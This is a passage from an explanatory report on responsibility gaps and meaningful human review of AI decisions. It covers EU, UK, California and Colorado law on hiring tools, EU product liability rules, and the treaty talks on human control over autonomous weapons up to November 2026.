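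In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon (2025) connect these disagreements with older disputes about responsibility in general. That seems right, because the two sides often mean different things by "responsible". Many people may owe the rejected applicant an explanation even if none of them deserves punishment. Kiener's claim that responsibility is abundant is therefore easiest to accept when "responsible" means answerable, and Matthias's claim that there is a gap is easiest to accept when it means deserving blame for a particular result.

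### Four gaps and what a named reviewer can close

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci address this ambiguity by separating four kinds of responsibility, each of which can be missing by itself. Many organisations respond to worries about responsibility by putting a named person in charge of checking outputs. The table shows how each kind can be missing when that person is a recruiter.

| Gap | What is missing | What a named recruiter can add |
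|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who can fairly take the blame for a wrong | Blame for her own carelessness, if she could have seen and corrected the error |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | Her reasons for accepting or overriding a score, if she can see what produced it |
| Public accountability | Public officials who can explain their decisions to a forum | A first person to ask, but seldom an account of how a contractor designed the tool |
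| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to act on it | Care over the files she sees |

The recruiter can do the most about moral accountability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because an AI system produced it. A recruiter who can see the reasons for each score could avoid this problem by telling an applicant why she agreed with the tool.

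Public accountability arises when the employer is a public body, such as a city council. Officials who dealt with people face to face used to exercise much of the discretion in public agencies. Digital systems have moved much of this discretion to the programmers who translate the law into software and the analysts who handle the data. Many of them work for private firms that do not answer to voters. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors that could not or would not explain failures in US state welfare systems. Naming an official at the end of the process does not return that discretion to public officials.

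Active responsibility is the duty to prevent future harm. Some people do not recognise this duty. A technology manager, for example, may sincerely believe that her job is to make convenient products and that their effects on privacy are someone else's concern. Others recognise the duty but lack the training to fulfil it or the strength to resist pressure from above, as may happen to soldiers using a new weapon. Naming a reviewer can make the problem worse if the developer's engineers assume that she will catch whatever they miss.

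Better explanations of the software would not close all four gaps either. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci observe that an explanation may come only after the harm and reach only a few specialists. They also think it can sometimes be fair to blame someone without an explanation, if that person deployed a system knowing it was opaque.

### Many hands

Some harms seem to leave a responsibility gap but have little to do with learning machines. Bovens's problem of many hands, in which outsiders cannot tell who contributed what, is older than AI. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about it in 1980 in relation to public officials, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in the 1990s.

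Suppose the developer trained the hiring tool on past staff records in which few successful employees had career gaps, so the tool deducts points for gaps. Its sales team left this penalty out of the brochure. An outside contractor connected the tool to the employer's application form but did not transfer the box for recent courses. The personnel manager set a pass mark of 50, and the recruiter confirmed the rejections. The applicant who spent her gap on a relevant course loses 15 points and fails. Each person involved can blame somebody else, and several have fairly good excuses. For example, the contractor did not know about the penalty, and the recruiter never saw the missing box.

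Anyone with all the facts could have predicted the result, so Matthias's argument does not apply, but no one person had them all. More transparent software would help less here than a record of who could change which part. *Accountability Is A Design Property* (Cockburn, 2026) recommends keeping such records as "responsibility maps" that cover suppliers, deployers and operators and match who is technically able to change what. With such a map, the applicant or a court would at least know whom to question.

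Even then, each person's blame may be small compared with the harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci borrow a comparison with pollution, where holding individuals liable for their tiny shares would make little sense, though others may still criticise them. In the hiring case, holding the two organisations responsible is more practical. Constantino (2025), in *Accountable AI*, argues that both developer and deployer must have duties, and warns that describing AI systems as fully autonomous gives both a way to escape those duties. Air Canada in effect tried this defence in a case over its chatbot and lost.

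### The moral crumple zone

When many people contribute to a harm, others may blame whoever was closest to it rather than nobody. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The usual example is the fatal Uber crash of 2018, after which prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

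A responsibility gap, where nobody seems to deserve the blame, can lead to a moral crumple zone, where someone gets more blame than she deserves. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention Danaher's earlier concern that when people cannot find a proper target for their anger, they may look for a scapegoat. A recruiter is an easy scapegoat because her name is on the file, while the developer's choices may be hard to discover and protected as trade secrets.

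Cockburn makes a similar complaint about "human-in-the-loop" arrangements. If reviewers lack time, training or authority, or cannot see how the system behaves, he writes, "the human becomes the default liability holder while lacking real control." Cockburn works for an engineering company and was writing on a technology trade body's website. He gives no figures on how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible because an organisation can appoint a reviewer much more easily than it can give her the power to change outcomes.

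Ben Wagner raised the underlying question in the title of his 2019 article, *Liable, but Not in Control?* In law, a person or company can be liable without control. For example, employers commonly pay for their staff's mistakes. But according to Sterz and colleagues, a recruiter without causal power and epistemic access does not deserve moral blame. An employer that gives her neither should carry the responsibility itself.

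### Giving reasons and paying damages

Matthias deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of his paper, which makes the responsibility gap look harder to close than it is. Answerability, the duty to give reasons, can exist without legal liability, the duty to bear a legal consequence such as paying compensation. The reverse is also possible, since a company may pay an injured customer through its insurer without explaining what went wrong.

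Lawmakers can close a gap in compensation without finding anyone at fault, by deciding in advance who pays. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci support fair compensation but warn against "legal solutionism", the belief that new liability rules would be enough. Liability law generally requires provable harm, so it does not cover risky conduct that happened to hurt nobody. A rich company may also prefer to pay damages and carry on as before. These are good reasons to want other forms of accountability too, but they are weaker objections to liability without fault, since a firm that must pay for every defect has at least some financial reason to look for defects.

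### EU product liability for software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers and certain other businesses liable for some harms from defective products, regardless of fault (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). Its definition of a product now includes software and AI systems, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026*.

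If the software in an insulin pump miscalculates a dose and injures a patient, the patient must show that the product was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it. He does not have to show that anyone at the company was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence in an understandable form, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

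These rules avoid much of Matthias's problem, because the manufacturer's knowledge and control no longer decide whether the patient gets paid. One defence partly brings the problem back. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time of release was not advanced enough to discover the defect. A company might try to use this defence for behaviour that its system learned later. Member states may depart from the defence, so two patients with the same injury could get different results in different countries. Finland will continue to exclude it, whereas Germany is keeping it, except for genetic engineering products.

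Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU set in a correction to the original text. By about August 2026, the law firm Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve that had draft legislation and seven that had taken first steps. It knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

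The directive will do little for the rejected job applicant. It covers property damage, the loss or corruption of data, and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. Its recitals state that purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability under it.

A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims that do depend on fault, would have come closer to his case. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example of a claim that the directive would make easier. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

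An applicant who suspects discrimination must now rely on existing national and EU law. EU equality law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once the applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, but an applicant who received only a rejection email may have no such facts.

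## What laws and regulators require of the human reviewer

A rejected applicant who lacks the facts to support a discrimination claim may still object that nobody properly considered his application. Several laws address that complaint by setting conditions for the person who reviews an AI system's output. Under European data protection law and California's privacy regulations, sufficient human review exempts a decision from the special rules for automated decisions. The EU AI Act and two newer American laws instead require human oversight or review.

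### Review as a way out of the rules

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, an organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented.

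Article 22 does not define "solely", so an employer might try to avoid the rule by having someone approve automated decisions without reviewing them. The EU's data protection regulators tried to prevent this in joint guidelines, last revised in 2018. Under these guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The UK has since loosened its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. A UK employer may now let a tool reject applicants by itself if it gives them certain information and a way to contest the result. Stricter conditions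 apply if the decision relies even partly on sensitive data, such as health information. This could include an applicant's statement that she took a year off for cancer treatment.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". On 31 March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on what this means, and it closed the consultation on 29 May (ICO, 2026). Hogan Lovells (2026) expected a final version that summer, but the ICO had apparently not published one by early October. The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

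California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* explains that "substantially replaces" means using a system's output to make a decision without human involvement. According to the law firm Kegler Brown, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If any of these is missing, the regulations apply. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

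Littler's *California's Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* suggests that employers consider adding adequate human review to avoid these requirements. That could be good for applicants, since an employer avoids the requirements only by giving them a real review. But the employer first judges for itself whether its review is adequate, and an applicant who receives a standard rejection email can hardly check. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) raise a similar worry about the GDPR in *Humanwashing*. They expect that most AI systems fall outside the rules on solely automated decisions because a human has some role, and that outsiders may learn very little about what that human does.

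### When the score is already the decision

Two companies can also divide the work so that neither seems to make an automated decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied lenders with scores it had calculated to predict whether people would repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA about her score. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

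The EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice wanted to avoid a gap in protection, because if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

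The developer of the hiring tool might score applications on its own servers and send the employer only the numbers. If the recruiter then rejects nearly everyone who scores below 50, the score itself could count as the decision, and Article 22 would apply to the developer even though a human confirmed each rejection. But the ruling concerned credit, and the Court did not say how often a company must follow a score before the company "draws strongly" on it. A very low override rate would help an applicant's case, but recruiters would also rarely override an accurate tool.

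The judgment does not bind UK courts, but the ICO has suggested something similar. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the ICO advised that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. This test is more useful than the override rate alone because it requires evidence of what the reviewer did.

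The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies whether the human or the score made the decision, as long as the system's output is more than a minimal factor in a consequential decision and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. A careful recruiter can therefore take an employer outside California's privacy rules for automated decisions, but the employer remains subject to Colorado's law.

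### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets requirements for a system before anyone uses it to make a decision. Its strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems, which include tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Article 14 requires the developer to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The developer may build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people assigned to oversight must be able to:

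- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what it misses, despite contrary evidence
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

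The Act requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". McGregor and Ng asked Google who decides what is appropriate. The same question applies to the Act, but here a regulator or court can eventually answer it.

Article 26 requires a deployer, such as an employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and generally keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities.

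These duties address a split that worried Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, in which the developer understands a system's weaknesses and the deployer answers for its effects. In the hiring case, the developer could no longer assume that employers would discover the penalty for career gaps themselves. But neither article requires a person to read each application. The recruiter might oversee a tool that sends rejections overnight, so the employer could comply with Article 14 and still be making solely automated decisions under the GDPR, which also applies. The Act does require individual checks for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. Two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

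Employers do not have to meet these requirements yet. They were due to apply to recruitment tools from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July 2026 and delayed them. According to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), the main high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety legislation.

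### Dismissals in California and second looks in Colorado

California's No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947, covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, a year after vetoing a broader bill, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output for that decision if the reviewer cannot corroborate the decision or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

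The reviewer may corroborate the output with other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews, or with the same data that the system used. Using the same data is a weak check. Suppose a system recommends dismissing a warehouse worker because his scanner logs show twelve slow hours, but the scanner was broken. A manager who rereads the logs will find the same twelve hours. She would have to speak to the worker or his supervisor to learn about the fault.

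Colorado's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers hiring, lending, housing, insurance, health care and public benefits. A person who gets an adverse outcome can ask for "meaningful human review", which the deployer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law does not require anyone to review a decision before it takes effect. The reviewer must be trained for the review and have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. She must consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output". She must also have enough information to understand the system's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data it uses and the main factors behind the output.

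Much of this information has to come from the developer. From January 2027, developers must tell deployers about each system's known limitations and the categories of data used to train it and, where applicable, give them instructions for human review. For example, a developer that knows its tool assesses people with career gaps inaccurately would have to tell deployers.

Colorado's Department of Law proposed detailed rules for human review on 11 August 2026. The law firm Duane Morris (2026) reports that the reviewer could not be the person who made the original decision or, whenever feasible, that person's subordinate. Senior management could not steer her, and the employer would have to protect her from retaliation. She could not use automated decision-making technology in the review. The employer would have 45 days to complete the review and reply with reasons specific to the evidence,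 and would have to record whether the reviewer changed the outcome and why. The rules were still proposals in mid-October, with a public hearing scheduled for 26 October.

A federal lawsuit has delayed enforcement of Colorado's AI law, SB 26-189. The US Department of Justice joined the case in April 2026, when it concerned the earlier law that SB 26-189 has since replaced. According to Legal 500, an agreed court order bars the attorney general from enforcing either law, including by investigating alleged violations, until well after the rules become final. The plaintiff has 28 days from the rules' adoption to ask for a preliminary injunction, and the attorney general can then act only on violations that occur more than 14 days after the court decides that request. The statute remains valid, but people cannot sue under it themselves, so an employer that ignores it faces little risk for now.

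### Authority, knowledge and time

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) explains what makes human involvement in a decision meaningful under the UK rules. The reviewer should assess the decision while she can still affect it, and should have the discretion and authority to change the outcome. She should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. She should also consider the data and factors behind the decision.

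Most of these laws and guidelines give the reviewer authority over a single output. Only the EU AI Act and a checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, go much beyond that. The AI Act requires a way to stop the system. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, recommends that operators have "stop-the-line" authority to halt a whole system when they suspect a systemic fault, without risk of reprisal. In the hiring case, that authority would let a recruiter act for all 60 people with career gaps, not only the five whose odd scores she noticed.

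Reviewers also need information that the system did not have. Suppose again that an outside contractor failed to transfer the box for recent courses from the application form to the hiring tool. A reviewer who saw only the tool's inputs could check every figure and still miss the course. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published GDPR guidance on this problem in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that assessors must consider all relevant factors, including those beyond the algorithm's inputs. Colorado's requirement to consider primary evidence should have much the same effect, because the reviewer would have to go back to the application form.

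The Dutch guidance gives organisations examples and questions about people, technology, design, process and governance, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). It is more a practical aid than a summary of settled law. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, drew on scientific literature, its staff's experience and "some court decisions" for its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025).

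Time gets the least attention, and none of the statutes sets a minimum time or a maximum number of files. When the Dutch authority announced its consultation, it warned that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome of a decision (the announcement is reproduced in Privacy Web's *Consultatie betekenisvolle menselijke tussenkomst bij algoritmische besluitvorming*). The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and breaks after demanding decisions. If the recruiter spent five minutes on each of 400 applications, she would need more than 33 hours. If her employer gave her one day, she would have little more than a minute for each, and she would have to rely on general words such as "meaningful" or "support" to show that this was too little.

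| Test | Authority | Competence | Information | Time | When the review happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with regulators' guidance | Change the decision | Enough to change the decision | All relevant data, including factors the system did not use | Dutch warning about time pressure | As part of the decision |
| UK Article 22A, with draft guidance | Discretion to alter the decision | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | Data and factors behind the decision | No figure | Before the decision takes effect, in every case |
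| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Override outputs and stop the system | Necessary competence and training | Capacities, limitations and how to interpret outputs | "Support", but no figure | While the system is in use |
| EDPS checklist (voluntary) | Override outputs and stop the system | Subject expertise and training on automation bias | Plain-language reasons and confidence scores | Workload limits and breaks | During use, with later audits |
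| California privacy regulations | Make or change the decision | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Output and other relevant information | Not mentioned | As part of the decision |
| California SB 947 | Employer may not use an output that the reviewer rejects | Not mentioned | Data behind the output or other evidence | Not mentioned | Before the employee gets notice of the decision |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Approve, modify or override | Training for the review | Primary evidence, main factors and limitations | 45 days to reply under the proposed rules, but no time per file | Afterwards, on request |

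### The tests applied to the hiring tool

In one example, an applicant scored 41 after a hiring tool took off 15 points for a career gap. Without the penalty he would have scored 56, above the pass mark of 50. The recruiter saw his score and CV and had the power to put him through, but she confirmed the rejection because nobody had told her about the penalty.

In the UK, her review would probably not count as meaningful, because she did not understand the tool's limitations or the factors behind the score. The employer would have unintentionally made a solely automated decision, and would owe the applicant the safeguards required for such decisions. California's privacy regulations would probably lead to the same result, although the employer could argue that she knew how to "use" a score out of 100 without knowing how the tool calculated it. Under the AI Act, the developer would be at fault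 if its instructions left out the penalty, and the employer would be if it had the information but never trained her. In Colorado, the applicant could ask for a second review by someone with access to the main factors behind his score, who should then discover the penalty. SB 947 would not help him because he is not an employee.

The ICO requires human involvement in every decision before it takes effect, so occasional spot checks are not enough. If the recruiter reads only the applications that score above 50, every rejection below that mark is solely automated. In Colorado, the applicant gets a review only after the rejection, when the employer may already have hired someone else. The proposed rules would require employers to suspend an adverse outcome during the review where possible, but an employer may not want to leave a job unfilled for 45 days.

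The ICO also does not count designing or building a system as human involvement in the system's decisions. So the tool that passed Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions, with clear criteria, tests before use and a well-informed manager, would still make solely automated decisions whenever it sent out rejections overnight. Their conditions concern whether people control what a system does in general, while the legal test concerns whether anyone considered this applicant before the employer rejected him. An employer could reasonably want to satisfy both.

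### What the undefined terms leave open

SB 947 does not define "primarily relies", the phrase that triggers the duty to corroborate, and the National Law Review (2026) predicts litigation over it. If a manager reads a system's recommendation, glances at a personnel file and dismisses the employee, the employer could claim that the file was the main reason. The act makes that claim harder to sustain. In a case about these duties, once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice.

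The burden matters only if someone brings a case. Another article in the National Law Review (2026) criticises the act because employees cannot sue for lost wages or emotional distress. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors are mainly responsible for enforcing the act, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. Employees may be able to seek penalties on the state's behalf under a separate law. A large company might find it cheaper to pay $500 than to carry out a proper review, though a prosecutor can also seek an injunction and punitive damages.

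Colorado's statute does not define "commercially reasonable", but the proposed rules would require an employer that refuses a review to prove, with specific evidence, that the review would be unreasonable. The employer would have to weigh factors such as the harm to the person, whether it is reversible, the likely value of the review, its cost and the employer's size. The rules would presume that a review is reasonable when someone has suffered a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, but this might not cover a rejected job applicant. A small firm with 340 rejected applicants could argue, perhaps correctly, that it cannot review them all, but it would have to explain why it could afford to screen them.

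Colorado's requirement that reviewers not "default to the system output" may be even harder to apply, because a reviewer who often agrees with the tool may still have examined each case. The proposed rules require written reasons, which would help show whether she did, unless she copies the same paragraph into every file.

### Ben Green's case against human oversight policies

All these tests assume that a reviewer with enough authority, training and information will improve decisions. Ben Green challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Of the 41 policies he examined on government use of algorithms, some restrict solely automated decisions, some emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be meaningful.

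Green concluded from existing research that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by falsely reassuring agencies. In a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, he writes that the policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid accountability for the harm. His survey covers the policies' wording and assumptions, so it cannot show how often oversight failed in the agencies that followed them.

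Green proposed that institutions should have to justify a system before they use it. An agency would first show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the system only with democratic approval. Before signing a contract for a hiring tool, for example, a city council would have to test whether recruiters notice when the tool wrongly penalises applicants.

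Some legal scholars accept much of the criticism but see uses for human reviewers beyond correcting errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that people in automated systems may also, for example, protect the dignity of the person affected or give that person someone to hold accountable. On this view, a reviewer who catches few mistakes may still be worth having, provided lawmakers decide what the reviewer's role is and equip the reviewer for it. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux considers that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes institutional checks on them such as collective decisions and periodic mandates. Neither paper shows that oversight catches errors, and the argument from dignity is a poor defence of a reviewer who spends a minute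 on a file and never speaks to the applicant.

The newer laws partly address Green's objection. They describe the reviewer's work more precisely than a ban on solely automated decisions, and both the AI Act and Colorado's law require developers to supply information the reviewer needs. But an employer can satisfy California's three-part test or Colorado's definition without any evidence that its reviewers make better decisions than the tool alone. The AI Act comes closer to Green's proposal, because developers must test high-risk systems before selling them. Public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that score credit applicants, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use and describe their oversight arrangements. They must notify an authority of the results but do not need public approval.

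The EDPS checklist is closest to Green's view of the evidence. It warns that human oversight is no "silver bullet" and advises against putting a system into production if it often needs human intervention to avoid harm. It recommends measuring how many errors operators detect, inserting deliberate anomalies to see if they notice, and testing how well they make decisions without the system. An employer that did this would soon know whether its recruiters could spot a wrongly penalised applicant. But the checklist is a voluntary self-assessment tool for EU institutions, and the EDPS does not intend it as a formal test of compliance.

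## Human control over weapons in military policy and treaty talks

The GDPR and the EU AI Act set conditions for the human role in decisions about individuals, but no treaty does this for the use of weapons. States have spent more than a decade discussing whether to write one. Much of the discussion has been about "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013.

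### Article 36 and control over individual attacks

The group, Article 36, takes its name from the treaty article that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. Its paper *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* examined a British defence minister's promise, made a month earlier, that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". A 2011 doctrine note from his ministry seemed to conflict with that promise. According to the note, an unmanned aircraft that fired based on its own sensor data, without human approval, would be "entirely legal" if its software properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

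The two statements are consistent only if "human control" means very little. Article 36 pointed out that a human always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, and argued that this is clearly not enough. It asked the government to commit itself to "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with at least three requirements:

- **Information:** the operator and the planners know about the target area, the aims of the mission, the likely effects, and why any specific object has come up as a target.
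- **Action:** a human operator takes a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability:** the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for its outcome.

The words "individual attacks" matter as much as the list. Article 36 accepted that one attack can include several objects, but held that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need timely consideration of the target and its surroundings. Its reason was that international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. No formula defines "excessive", so somebody has to make a moral judgement about the circumstances.

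UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people were using the phrase "meaningful human control" without adding "individual attacks", which left unclear whether they meant control over a weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack. The philosophers' tracking and tracing conditions, for example, apply to a whole system of people and machines.

### The American standard

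The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), which replaced a 2012 version, instead requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group means, for example, a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than all tanks of one model.

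Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the new version of the directive kept ambiguous wording from the old one. The ambiguity is deliberate. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no single level of human judgement suits every case. The directive also does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, as an article in War on the Rocks emphasises.

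The directive is much firmer about procedure. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before the weapons enter service. They verify, among other things, that the weapon allows appropriate human judgement, that testing was realistic and that operators can understand it. McGregor and Ng asked Google who decides what is appropriate; under the directive, these officials do. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles are exempt from this review if an operator supervises them, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

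Congress may turn the standard into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would require appropriate human judgement and "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### What each standard asks of a commander

Suppose a commander wants to destroy mobile missile launchers in a district 20 kilometres across. She can send armed drones that will search for six hours and strike any launcher their sensors recognise, without anyone approving the individual strikes.

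Under the directive, these drones are autonomous, since "any launcher of this type" describes a class of targets rather than a specific group. The senior officials must have approved them for this kind of use. The commander and her operators need to understand what the drones can and cannot do. The drones must stay within the area and period she intends, and must break off or request operator input if they cannot. She must also follow the law of war and her rules of engagement, so launching could be unlawful if she expected the launchers to be beside a crowded market. But she does not have to know which launcher the drones will hit, or see it before they fire.

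The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* interprets the American standard more strictly, as requiring that commanders and operators be able to intervene in a system and override it. The directive does call for clear procedures to deactivate a weapon's functions. But it defines autonomous weapons to include those that need no input after activation, and weapons with a supervising operator are only one type.

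Article 36's requirements are harder to meet. When the commander launches the drones, she cannot know why they will pick a specific vehicle, because they have not found it yet. She would also be starting several attacks in different places, and a column of refugees could arrive in the fifth hour. Approving each strike would solve both problems. She might also narrow the mission, for instance to ten minutes over an empty valley where she knows the launchers are parked. Article 36 acknowledged that people defend ships' automatic anti-missile guns on similar grounds, because the operator understands the sensor and limits where and how long it runs. It did not work out how tight such limits must be, and states have been arguing about that since.

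### The Geneva talks to November 2026

Countries have discussed human control over weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be legally binding.

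The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, their chair later told a preparatory committee, according to a UN transcript. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. An earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), indicates what the experts were discussing. It would prohibit using lethal autonomous weapons to attack civilians and bar states from making or acquiring any that cannot be used lawfully. It also refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control".

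Agreement on that phrase did not settle its meaning. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors the talks, reports that the chair moved it from the part of the draft about existing law to the part about obligations specific to these weapons. The move could suggest a new duty, but Turkey said in a statement transcribed by the United Nations that references to control and judgement do not create a new legal standard or require constant direct human control throughout a weapon's use.

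Support for a treaty grew during the year. By August more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed to start them at the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November.

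The proposal failed. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, while around 100 countries wanted binding rules. In Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president said some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate. Early on 21 November the parties agreed that the experts would instead "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. According to Anews, the experts will also recommend its legal form, and a binding protocol remains possible.

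Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The campaigners have the better case if the aim was to limit weapons soon, because the same countries can block a binding protocol in 2028. Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly as another forum. A majority there could start negotiations over the military powers' objections, but the treaty would not bind states that refused to join.

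### Whether existing law is enough

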